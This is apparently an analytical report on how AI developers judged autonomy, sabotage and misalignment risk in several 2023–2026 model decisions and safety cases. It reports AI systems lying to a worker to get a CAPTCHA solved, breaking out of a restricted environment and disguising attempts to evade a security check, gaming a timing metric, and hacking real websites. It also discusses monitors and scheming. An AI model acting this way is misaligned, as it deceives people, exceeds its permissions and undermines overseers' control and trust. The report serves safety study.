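ARC connected the model to a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC wanted to know whether such a system, starting with a rented server and a little money, could earn more money, set up further copies and make itself more robust. It tested parts of this, such as installing an open language model on a new server and hiring people for small tasks through the website TaskRabbit. In the best-known episode, a TaskRabbit worker asked the model whether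 it was a robot. The model said it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the CAPTCHA for it.

ARC found that the versions of the model it tested were ineffective at replicating and acquiring resources on their own. It could not fine-tune the model and did not have access to the version OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and solve some problems better. To reach a reliable judgment, ARC would have needed both fine-tuning and access to the released version.

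In the *GPT-4 System Card* (2023), OpenAI argues that seeking power is optimal for most reward functions and many types of agents, citing the power-seeking theorems of Turner and colleagues, and says this is why it was particularly interested in testing for power-seeking. The theorems therefore influenced what GPT-4 was tested for. The evaluators used ordinary tasks, and nobody calculated POWER, the theorems' formal measure of power, for GPT-4.

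OpenAI's one-line summary omits most of the theorems' conditions, and GPT-4 was not an optimal policy for any objective. But running a test can require less evidence than accepting a conclusion, and the theorems did make the danger easier to take seriously.

It's harder to show that OpenAI would have skipped the tests without the theorems. The system card also gives an older, informal argument that a system can't reach its goal if it doesn't last long enough or lacks the resources. ARC's staff had their own reasons to worry about autonomous models. The tests measured only ability, so a version of GPT-4 that had a strong tendency to seek power but couldn't set up a server would have produced the same reassuring result.

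### Claude Opus 4.6 and the survey of 16 staff

By February 2026, Anthropic had many autonomy tests, but its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, passed most of them. Under its policy at the time, the company had to decide whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. If it could, Anthropic would have had to identify the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them. An agency measure might have helped there, because the argument would have been about goals rather than ability.

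| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic's reference level |
|---|---|---|
| Hard software problems | 21.24 of 45 solved on average | Half (22.5) |
| Internal research tasks, second set | 0.613 | 0.6 |
| Speeding up a piece of low-level code | 190 times faster, or 427 with an experimental setup | 300 times, equal to 40 hours of expert work |

Anthropic concluded that most of its automated tests could no longer rule out that the model had reached the threshold, and it based its decision mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff.

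The system card, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, describes more mixed survey answers than the headline result. Eleven people thought the model was unlikely to become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher, even with three months of work on its tools. Three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic contacted the other five, some of whom had given answers inconsistent with their view, such as a very low estimate of how much the model helped them. It reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. Anthropic gave the result as none of 16 in its February Risk Report.

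Staff had these doubts because they found that the model couldn't manage an ambiguous week-long task by itself, had too little knowledge of the organization's priorities to make trade-offs, and had difficulty revising a plan when new information arrived. Their estimates of how much it increased their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%.

METR examined this evidence in an outside review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Its main objection to the survey was that the lowest probability anyone could choose for the key question was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". The results would have been the same whether all 16 people put the chance at 40% or at 1%. Anthropic wanted to conclude that the risk was very low, but the survey couldn't distinguish a very low risk from a substantial one. Mowshowitz had made much the same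 complaint in February, arguing that a company has to rule the threshold out rather than just find it unlikely.

METR also thought the wording could have pushed people toward reassuring answers. Anthropic opened the survey by stating that it was one of the main inputs to the threshold decision, and put the key question in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. Contacting only the five people whose answers implied more risk could have had a similar effect. METR considered these issues minor, and saw no reason in the summaries it received to think Anthropic had pressed the five hard. It had stronger doubts about whether people can judge such things at all, because its earlier research had found them poorly calibrated about AI's effect on their work.

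The published result was wrong in one case. Anthropic had counted one of the five people as a no, although that person had never directly answered that the chance was below 50%. METR (2026) treated this as a significant issue in its original review, but dropped the point from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the Risk Report.

Even a perfect survey would have left a larger gap in the argument. Anthropic reasoned that a model unable to automate research fully posed little risk of this kind. METR replied that AI systems could do all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people still chose the direction, and that progress could speed up enormously without full automation. METR also wanted an argument for treating AI research as an early warning for other fields, such as weapons development.

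METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It would probably have disagreed based on the Risk Report alone, but its own test results persuaded it, along with months of public use without a credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Most of the evidence supporting Anthropic's decision, including those months of public use, came after the release, so Anthropic couldn't have relied on it when it decided.

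METR's review was not fully independent because Anthropic could veto its publication, but Anthropic made no redactions and METR published criticism of the company's central evidence. METR recommended that the survey include more people, use neutral wording and add an answer option such as "<1% chance". It also suggested tracking quantities that change earlier, such as algorithmic efficiency and research spending.

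No agency measure influenced this decision at any of the four degrees. The survey asked whether a model could replace a colleague, and the model's GD or MEG score wouldn't have shown whether it could.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the slope ratio

Two months later, Anthropic had a number to use when it assessed Claude Mythos Preview. Under its revised policy, a model crossed the research threshold if it could replace the company's researchers or dramatically sped up AI progress.

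Anthropic used the slope ratio of its capabilities index to check whether progress had sped up. Its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview puts the ratio between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on the breakpoint. Anthropic had meant to use the ratio to rule the threshold out, because AI can't have sped up progress if progress hasn't sped up at all. It couldn't do that with a ratio this high, so it had to find out what had caused the increase.

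Anthropic gave four reasons to think that AI was not responsible. One was that the people behind the main advances said in interviews that the AI models of the time had not helped them significantly. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence, but also the hardest to substantiate in public, because the details would reveal its research. It gave outside reviewers more information.

Anthropic also pointed out that the slope reflects work done with older models, so it can't show what Mythos Preview will contribute to the next ones. This is true, but it isn't very reassuring. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, objects in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that if weaker models had already sped up research, we should expect a stronger one to speed it up more.

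The third reason was that more productive staff don't speed up progress proportionally. Technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI (the geometric mean of widely varying answers). But research also needs computing power for experiments, and Anthropic estimated that progress sped up by less than a factor of two overall. It calculated that doubling the speed of progress this way would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger.

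Redwood Research offers a simple model of the same relationship, which we can write as:

speed of AI progress = 2/3 × (speedup of staff)^0.55 + 1/3

The exponent is below 1 because faster staff still have to share the same computing power. The final third represents progress from larger training runs, which faster staff don't affect. A fourfold speedup gives 2/3 × 2.14 + 1/3, or about 1.76. Doubling progress requires a speedup of about 5.3, far below the fortyfold gain that Anthropic's estimate implies.

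The post treats any exponent from 0.3 to 0.7 as somewhat plausible. With a fourfold speedup, that range gives between 1.3 and 2.1 times the normal pace of progress, so the model could fall well short of the threshold or just exceed it. The post's author doubts the fourfold figure more than the arithmetic, and guesses that the true speedup was about 1.55 times, which under the same formula would make progress only 18% faster. Anthropic had not published the survey question or its definition of productivity, so readers had to guess whether the effect was modest or drastic.

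Anthropic's last reason came from checking early reports that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions by itself. Each contribution was real but either smaller than people had thought or of a different kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out an approach a person had specified.

The most important reason was that the model did not seem close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer made this judgment after the company had used the model heavily in daily work. Anthropic published examples of the model's failures to give outsiders some idea of the basis for the judgment. In one, a user found four factual errors in a tutorial the model had written, even after asking twice for the facts to be checked. In another, the model had made some code faster, then ran about 160 more experiments, mostly repeating identical code to get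 a faster time by chance, and recorded an outlier as a new best.

The second example was evidence of poor scientific judgment, but it also showed a model working hard to improve its assigned metric. An evaluator who scored goal-directedness by the recorded timing would have counted the repeated runs in the model's favor. They counted against it here because Anthropic's threshold depends on whether the model does good research.

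A new survey supported the decision less clearly than the one in February. Of 18 participants, one thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the answers with the participants, because earlier numbers had fallen after such discussions, but it didn't hold them this time. In another outside test, Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five key insights in an unpublished research task, compared with two for Opus 4.6. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find and test those four.

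Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. It also acknowledged that its judgments of capability increasingly relied on subjective impressions. Because of the slope ratio, the company explained its reasoning in more detail than it otherwise might have, but the decision rested on the officer's judgment. The ratio measures ability rather than agency, so the decision would not have rested on an agency measure even if the ratio had determined it.

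Anthropic instead restricted the release because of the model's hacking ability. In testing, Mythos Preview found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers with little human guidance. It solved every challenge in the 35-task version of a hacking benchmark on every attempt. Outside testers reported that it was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than 10 hours. It failed in a simulated industrial control system, and it found no new way out of a well-configured, up-to-date sandbox (a sealed-off computer environment).

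The same skills could help defenders repair software or help attackers break into it. Anthropic gave access only to selected partners, mostly organizations that maintain important software, and limited them to cybersecurity work. It said explicitly that its scaling policy did not require this. The company therefore made its biggest sacrifice without a threshold that called for it, after seeing what the model could do to real software. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a skeptical blog post, relays Amodei's later estimate that holding the model back from February to June probably gave up much of a several-month lead.

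The assessment did use one phrase from the theory of agency. Anthropic's sabotage threshold refers to "autonomous, goal-directed operation", and Anthropic judged that it applied to Mythos Preview and to some earlier models. Anthropic does not appear to have used any score for goal-directedness to reach that judgment, so the theory influenced only the vocabulary. Because the threshold applied, Anthropic separately assessed the risk from misalignment, which it rated very low but higher than for previous models.

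### OpenAI's pause of a long-running model

The sabotage threshold concerns what a model might do if it misused its abilities. OpenAI ran into a milder version of this problem in 2026 with an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. OpenAI gave employees limited access to the model and monitored what it did.

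OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what went wrong. In one case, the user had told the model to share its results only inside the company, but the model followed the benchmark's instructions to publish them. Its restricted environment blocked publication, so it spent about an hour finding a weakness and then published the results. In another case, it tried to obtain solutions that other systems had submitted privately. A security check stopped it, so it disguised its next attempt to evade the check. It openly described what it was doing, both to the user and in its written reasoning.

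Earlier models had usually stopped at such obstacles and returned to the user. Persistence matters even if a model is no better at any single step. Suppose each attempt to get past a barrier has a 1% chance of success. A model that stops after five attempts gets through about 5% of the time, while one that makes 200 attempts gets through about 87% of the time. A barrier that seemed reliable over years of ordinary use can therefore fail within a day when a model tries it repeatedly.

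OpenAI paused access. Its tests before deployment had not captured the behavior, and employees and monitors noticed it only while the model was in use. The company turned the incidents into new tests. It had also found that models got worse at remembering their instructions as a task went on, so it trained the model to remember them during long tasks. It also built a monitor that reviews a whole sequence of actions and can stop the session. To check the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access, and had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks before it published its account on July 20.

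No agency measure appears in that account. Yet of the five decisions, this is the one where we might most expect such a measure to have helped, because goal-directedness measures are meant to capture something close to persistence toward an objective.

GD is the most natural candidate because it compares what a model achieves with what its abilities would allow. An earlier model that could have found the weakness but gave up would have scored low, and the new model would have scored high, so in principle GD measures the change that caused the trouble. But the published block-stacking tasks were already nearly saturated in early 2025, and they don't include a forbidden shortcut. A company trying to build a model that could work on hard problems for days would also have welcomed a high score.

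To use MEG before the first incident, an evaluator would have had to think of the right goal among the countless things a long-running model might do. After the incident, it's easy to write "the results appear on a public website" as a utility function and check how well it predicts the model's actions. A search for secret goals could also have missed the unwanted goal, because it came from the task instructions and not from some hidden aim of the model's.

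The previous model is a sensible default process for measuring bits of optimization here. If it never escapes its restricted environment in 1,000 runs, a new model that reliably does so has exerted roughly 10 bits or more of optimization toward escaping. But an evaluator can calculate this only if they are already recording escapes, and the first escape would be enough to raise the alarm without any calculation.

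Tests that count forbidden shortcuts would have had a better chance. In *Instrumental Choices*, models took forbidden shortcuts far more often when the official route was blocked, and OpenAI's model met the same kind of obstacle. A version with much longer tasks and barriers that a model could get through by persisting might well have given warning. Since that study draws on the power-seeking theorems, formal theory could have helped indirectly, as it did with GPT-4. OpenAI reports, without giving figures, that improving the model's results on tests built from real incidents led to safer behavior in actual use, which gives some support to this approach.

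The new monitor is also closer to the theory than OpenAI's wording suggests. OpenAI wants it to consider "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?" That means inferring a goal from a record of behavior, a problem that *Agents and Devices*, by Orseau and colleagues, formalized. OpenAI doesn't mention their method or describe the monitor as calculating a probability for each possible goal. The monitor resembles the theory because both address the same problem, and there is no sign that the theory influenced the design.

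Unauthorized behavior was again a concern in September, when OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers objected. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorized behavior.

### Anthropic's delay of its next training run

Anthropic had also paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks because of two incidents reported in late July, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). By contrast, no incident prompted the delay that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on November 30.

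Anthropic postponed pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei wanted the time to strengthen security and improve alignment, and said the aim was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", according to an Associated Press story that WPXI published as *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January.

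The announcement came in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which argues that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build and govern AI. Whether people lose control of a model therefore depends partly on how carefully a company trains it and how well the company can look inside it. Two months earlier, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) had argued that more time was necessary because AI had been advancing very fast since about the summer and work on preventing the risks had to catch up.

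That concern is based on METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers believed that AI was much of the reason. Anthropic had looked for this kind of speedup when it assessed Mythos Preview in April, but it attributed the faster progress at that time to human research. The estimate measures how fast capabilities are improving, though, and the public explanation doesn't link any particular value to a delay of a particular length.

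Other figures in the announcement measure effort. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a Spanish-language report, relays that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems and had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, with more than 100 others to follow. These figures show that the company was using the time for this work, but they don't measure how safe the next model will be or how much waiting until January reduces its risk.

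Amodei explained the size of the delay by comparing Anthropic with its competitors. He considers six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. This comparison shows how far the delay sets Anthropic back against competitors, but not how long security and alignment work should take. The company will rely on its own judgment to decide that in January.

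In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project call the essay a step in the right direction, but argue that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. They would rather pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that good choices can make the risk very small. Neither side has an accepted measure of how likely a model is to pursue dangerous goals, which would help settle this disagreement.

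Amodei would like the law to rely on measurement. In the essay, Amodei proposes that regulators block the training or deployment of models that pass capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, and prefers this to a cap on computing power. A qualified agency would set the thresholds. The essay doesn't suggest values for them, and it doesn't mention limiting optimization or goal-directedness.

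Outsiders can't check the delay very well. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see when pretraining begins. The company's share filing of October 26 had already disclosed a recent decision to delay pretraining by more than a month to protect the model's weights from theft. A false statement in such a filing carries legal risk, so Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic did postpone something. The filing also shows that Anthropic made the decision at least five weeks before the essay explained it. As far as Tech Trenches relays it, the filing mentions only theft, while the essay adds alignment as a reason for the delay.

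### Comparing the five decisions

| Decision | Main evidence made public | Outcome | Influence of an agency measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | ARC's tests of early versions | Release | Test design, through the power-seeking theorems |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Survey of 16 staff | Threshold judged uncrossed; release | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Daily use by staff, and separately cyber tests | Research threshold judged uncrossed; restricted release | Vocabulary, in the sabotage threshold |
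| OpenAI's long-running model, disclosed July 2026 | Incidents during monitored use | Access paused, then partly restored | None visible |
| Anthropic's next model, announced November 2026 | Executives' judgment of security, alignment and the pace of progress | Pretraining delayed | None visible |

Anthropic twice assessed whether a model had crossed its research threshold, and both times decided it had not, relying mainly on the opinions of people who used the model. In the other three decisions, a company held something back because of what a model had done to real software, what a model had done without permission, or its leaders' view that they needed more time. None of these three restrictions resulted from a score crossing a published threshold. Thresholds have affected other decisions. For example, Anthropic applied its stronger safeguards against biological and chemical weapons to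 Mythos Preview because the model's abilities were close to the threshold for those safeguards.

Formal theory clearly influenced only the earliest case, when almost no tests of autonomy existed and someone needed a reason to create them. By 2026 developers had many tests, and when a model saturated them, Anthropic turned to its own staff and to an index of capabilities. An agency measure would have added little, because Anthropic was asking whether a model could do a researcher's job. OpenAI, by contrast, had a model that kept trying when earlier ones, with the same instructions and much the same barriers, had stopped, and it had no measure that would have predicted this.

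## Safety cases that argue a model has no dangerous goals

Since October 2025, Anthropic has argued in a series of reports that its models are unlikely to sabotage the company or its research. Each report relies partly on a claim about the model's goals. A measure of goal-directedness would be most directly useful here, because it could support or undermine that claim.

### The pilot on Claude Opus 4

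At the time, Anthropic's scaling policy required an "affirmative case" about misalignment once a model crossed a certain research threshold. No developer was known to have written a complete one. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) practiced writing one for Claude Opus 4, which had not crossed the threshold. They call the result a risk report because it estimates the existing risk without arguing that the risk is below a preset level. In the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Bowman still calls the report the first document from a leading developer that could reasonably count as a safety case for loss of control through misalignment.

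Anthropic (2025) made three main claims in the pilot. Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work. It couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks, even when told to. It was also unlikely to have dangerous goals or values that stayed stable across interactions.

Only the last claim is about goals, and it depends on the other two. A model with a dangerous goal could behave well whenever people were watching, so good behavior is weak evidence against such a goal unless the model is bad at pretending. Anthropic argued that a model this error-prone would have revealed a dangerous goal if it had one. In one test, evaluators gave Opus 4 an ordinary task and a harmful side task to complete in secret. Opus 4 could not avoid mentioning the side task when it used extended reasoning.

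Anthropic was "moderately confident" that Opus 4 had no consistent, coherent dangerous goals, and rated the overall risk of sabotage as very low but not completely negligible. The team didn't agree on a precise probability. It also acknowledged that Opus 4 might take clearly misaligned actions in rare, isolated situations, so the evidence was more reassuring about long, careful plots than about harm from a single action.

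An internal team reviewed the pilot, as did METR in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). According to Bowman and colleagues, both reviews endorsed the risk rating but doubted some of the arguments and evidence. Anthropic expected that models might fairly soon be able to subvert many of the tests it had used.

### What Anthropic means by a coherent goal

Sabotage reports became routine sooner than Anthropic's policy required. By early 2026, the company found that showing a model had not crossed its research threshold took more subjective judgment than it liked. It had already promised a sabotage report for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold.

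Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy. Anthropic also included the argument in its first company-wide Risk Report in February, under a heading that begins "No dangerous coherent misaligned goals".

Anthropic defines "dangerous coherent misaligned goals" in words. A model has them if it could be motivated consistently, across a wide range of ordinary interactions, by goals that could lead it to commit potentially catastrophic sabotage. Such a model would pursue its goal flexibly in different situations and take opportunities to keep people from discovering it.

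Anthropic contrasts this with context-dependent misalignment, where a model takes on a dangerous goal in a narrow set of interactions and does nothing to advance or hide it elsewhere. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe models that misbehaved in simulated high-stakes tasks by covertly changing code, helping users commit fraud and mislabeling transcripts to influence what happened later.

MEG could come close to expressing the definition of coherence, because a coherent goal should help predict a model's choices in many different settings. But Anthropic doesn't state how many settings are enough or how much better the prediction has to be. Suppose a model seeks unnecessary permissions in a third of its coding tasks and never does so elsewhere. Careful readers might disagree about whether this is a coherent goal that only coding tasks give it a chance to pursue or a bad habit.

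The error-incoherence score of Hägele and colleagues doesn't settle such cases either, because it can't detect a goal hidden behind correct answers.

It's also unclear how often models develop the dangerous goals Anthropic wants to rule out. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* describes it as unproven that models can develop stable objectives that make undermining human control a lasting goal. If models rarely develop such objectives, Anthropic's claim is probably true, but evaluators have few natural examples to test their methods on.

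### The evidence about goals

Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to have dangerous goals because the model's training was unlikely to produce them, the company's tests found no sign of them, and the model was very unlikely to be able to hide them from those tests. The company considered none of these reasons sufficient alone, but found them persuasive together.

Experience with earlier models supports the first step. People had used Claude Opus 4.5 widely, including for fairly important work, and Anthropic would have expected warning signs if that model had been coherently pursuing a bad goal. Opus 4.6 had similar training and abilities, so Anthropic expected it to have similar goals. Anthropic acknowledged that it can't repeat this argument indefinitely. The argument works only if the previous model was nearly as capable, had similar training and showed no warning signs under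 close study.

The argument about training incentives is the part of the safety case closest to formal theory. Anthropic believed that its reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which it trains models, were too narrow to reward power-seeking. It knew of no "satisfactory crisp definition of narrowness" to check them against, so it gave Opus 4.5 the training code and asked the model to score every environment from 0 to 100.

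The scoring instructions were to assess whether an environment encouraged a model to optimize for broad effects on the real world, and whether acquiring resources, gaining influence or avoiding shutdown would help the model earn a high reward. No environment scored above 18, apart from a small minority where the grading failed to run. Environments for solving math problems scored highest.

These instructions refer almost directly to instrumental convergence, so the theory probably influenced the design of the check. But the score is a model's rating of a piece of code, and a different grader could give a different score from the same instructions. The score also describes the training task rather than the trained model.

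A formal measure might be easier to apply to a training environment than to a finished model, because the developer wrote the reward function and controls the environment. Suppose a model in one environment earns an average reward of 0.70 with ordinary permissions and 0.71 with an administrator's password, while in another environment the figures are 0.40 and 0.75. The second environment creates a much stronger incentive to obtain the password. This is a simplified version of the comparison behind POWER, which averages over many goals instead of using the environment's own reward. The developer would still have to choose which resources to test.

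Anthropic has also tried to create misaligned models on purpose, to see how easily they arise. One model that had learned to exploit its rewards sometimes behaved unacceptably, but so inconsistently that Anthropic attributed this to a general tendency to misbehave rather than a goal. Others were trained to lie about certain subjects but readily admitted it when questioned. In another experiment, researchers used heavy-handed training to instill a coherent bad objective, then needed more training to stop the model from confessing. Anthropic concluded that small mistakes in its normal training were unlikely to produce a coherently misaligned model. The experiments mostly used weaker models, from Claude Haiku 3.5 to Claude Sonnet 4.

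The second step relies on Anthropic's alignment assessment, which combines simulated scenarios, observation of early use inside and outside the company, outside testing, and interpretability (the study of a network's internal workings). Anthropic found no evidence of dangerous coherent goals in Opus 4.6. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, and found that neither spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research. But every model it tested could reliably tell the test scenarios from real use when asked, so the institute couldn't rule out that the models behaved differently because they recognized a test.

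Interpretability could eventually reduce this dependence on behavior. In February, Anthropic cited only limited interpretability work on recent models as further reassurance. By October, it called interpretability an important part of its assessments and had included it in all recent system cards. In the October update, it also acknowledged that it had tested its alignment arguments on deliberately misaligned models less than it had intended.

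### A larger jump in ability

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) is organized around whether the model would attempt something harmful and whether the attempt would succeed. Although Anthropic considered this model its best-aligned so far, it rated the risk as very low "but higher than for previous models", because Mythos Preview was much more capable and people used it with less supervision.

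Mythos Preview's greater ability also weakened the argument that it had no dangerous goals. It differed more from Opus 4.6 than earlier models had from their predecessors, so Anthropic gave less weight to its experience with earlier models. Anthropic was also less confident that its experiments with deliberately misaligned models applied to one this capable.

Anthropic repeated its check of the training environments and again found none that scored highly for power-seeking. People who reviewed the highest-scoring environments found nothing concerning. But the company said such a check might miss power-seeking that arises from training that rewards long-range planning. In theory, this training could teach a model to seek power in general, even if each environment rewarded only harmless results and so looked acceptable by itself.

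Anthropic expected this kind of misalignment to be less severe because it saw no reason for the misalignment to be coherent, strategic or covert. The claim that a model lacks coherent goals therefore depends partly on an expectation about how training generalizes, and scoring each environment separately can't confirm that expectation.

Mythos Preview sometimes took misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks. When Anthropic reviewed the model's behavior during training, it saw no clear case of a deceptive or highly surprising action that wasn't roughly aimed at solving the task, and no sign of an unexpected coherent goal. This matters for Anthropic's argument, but a model that breaks a rule to finish its task can still do damage.

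### The August breakdown of expected harm

In August, Anthropic expressed its argument as a formula. The Risk Report covered Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model called Model 2. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) quotes the company describing Model 2 as one of many exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release.

The August definition of misalignment applies to a single computation by a model in a particular context, not to the model as a whole. A computation is misaligned if it could influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution (Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have). Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes this definition and paraphrases several related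 ones. Misalignment is coherent if the model is working toward some goal or set of preferences that its developers don't want. Both definitions are stated in words and don't include a score.

The main breakdown doesn't use coherence. It depends on whether a form of misalignment is known, meaning that Anthropic has reason to think it exists, and on whether it is pervasive. Pervasive misalignment occurs over a broad range of inputs, so Anthropic would expect to see it in training or testing. Context-dependent misalignment needs conditions narrow enough that the company could plausibly miss it. The risk is then a sum:

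expected harm = harm from known misalignment + harm from unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment + harm from unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment

Each of the three terms is a product:

term = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × fraction of that harm left unmitigated

Here harm means catastrophic harm, and the sum covers misalignment that arises naturally and acts through one of eight listed routes, such as corrupting the training data of future models. Anthropic argues separately that the remaining risks are low. It judged the factors in words:

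| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it occurs | Fraction unmitigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has observed it | Low | Low |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very low | No separate rating | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Rated together with harm, as low | Rated together with probability, as low | Low |

An example with invented numbers shows how the formula behaves. Suppose known misalignment is certain to exist and would do 1 unit of harm, of which safeguards miss a tenth. Its term is 0.1. Unknown pervasive misalignment has a 1% chance of existing and would do 500 units of harm, of which safeguards miss half, so its term is 2.5. Unknown context-dependent misalignment has a 5% chance of existing and would do 20 units of harm, of which safeguards miss a tenth, so its term is 0.1. The total is 2.7 units, and more than 90% of it comes from pervasive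 misalignment that nobody has observed.

The factors also depend on each other. Anthropic's ratings rely heavily on the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and the company acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one did. In the example, a model that was good at concealment might have a 5% chance of pervasive misalignment, with none of the harm mitigated. That change alone would raise the total from 2.7 to 25.2.

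Mowshowitz calls the breakdown an accounting identity, which is true by definition but useful only if someone can measure the factors. Mowshowitz also doubts that context-dependent misalignment is much less dangerous, since the model might be misaligned only when it is confident nobody is testing it. Mowshowitz questions the rating for pervasive misalignment too, arguing that people are unlikely to have mitigated harm from misalignment they hadn't noticed.

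An earlier case also weakens the claim that Anthropic would have noticed. Mowshowitz points to an evaluation in which the model had unintended internet access in 141,006 runs. Three incidents involved hacking real websites, and Anthropic discovered the problem only in a later review. A long period without warning signs is less reassuring if such incidents can go unnoticed for a while.

Anthropic's claims implied that the covered risk was very low, but the company rated it "low" because it had become less certain after the incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* contrasts this with the "very low" rating in February. The increase therefore came from doubt about the argument, not from a new value for one of the factors in the formula.

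The breakdown is a formal model of risk rather than a measure of agency, because it adds up harm however the harm arises. A careless model with no lasting goals could have a high total if its developer gave it dangerous access, and a very determined model could have a total near zero if its goals were harmless. Two analysts with the same evidence also shouldn't be expected to get the same total, because the factors have only verbal ratings. A goal-directedness score could still be an input, most naturally as evidence about the probability of unknown pervasive misalignment.

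### Google DeepMind's argument from inability

Google DeepMind tried in 2025 to make a safety case that didn't depend on a model's goals. To scheme against its developer, a model needs situational awareness to recognize an opportunity and stealth to act on it unnoticed. If it lacks these abilities, it can't cause severe harm by scheming, whatever its goals.

Google's researchers built eleven tests of situational awareness and five of stealth. They argued that a model that failed these tests was almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm through scheming in real use. None of the leading models they tested showed a concerning level of either ability. The company's public documents don't make clear whether this safety case contributed to the decision to release Gemini 2.5 Pro.

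This argument is easier to test than Anthropic's because an evaluator can observe whether a model completes a task. But it no longer holds once models pass the tests. By November 2025, Google had reported that Gemini 3 Pro succeeded almost every time on three of the situational awareness tests that no earlier model had consistently solved. Its stealth results were similar to Gemini 2.5 Pro's, so part of the argument still held.

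In its safety reports on Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, Google judges it "highly unlikely" that either model would cause severe harm. Westover and Kaufman argue that the reports don't demonstrate this (*Gemini 4 safety reports don't demonstrate low loss-of-control risk*, post for Redwood Research, November 2026).

Anthropic's argument also weakens as models improve, though less visibly. Its evidence about goals comes largely from behavior, and it trusts that evidence partly because its models seem bad at hiding things. If models become good at hiding things, Google loses its main premise and Anthropic loses one reason to trust its tests. Developers would then most need an independent measure of a model's goals, but a score based only on behavior would have the same weakness as the tests it was meant to replace.

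### What a goal-directedness score would have to show

The existing measures would need to improve in several ways before a developer could use a numerical result in place of the premise that its model has no dangerous coherent goals.

The score would have to cover goals that the evaluator hadn't thought of. MEG's search for unknown goals gives only a lower bound on how well the best-fitting goal predicts the model's behavior, so a low result may mean only that the search failed, although a high result can show that some goal is guiding the system. A safety case needs an upper bound showing that no dangerous goal, including any the search missed, predicts the behavior better than a stated amount. Nobody has produced such a bound for a language model.

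A safety case would also have to distinguish a dangerous goal from the work people assign. An agent that repairs software all day will score highly for the goal of repairing software. An evaluator would need to measure how much adding a second goal, such as keeping access to the company's servers, improves predictions of the agent's actions.

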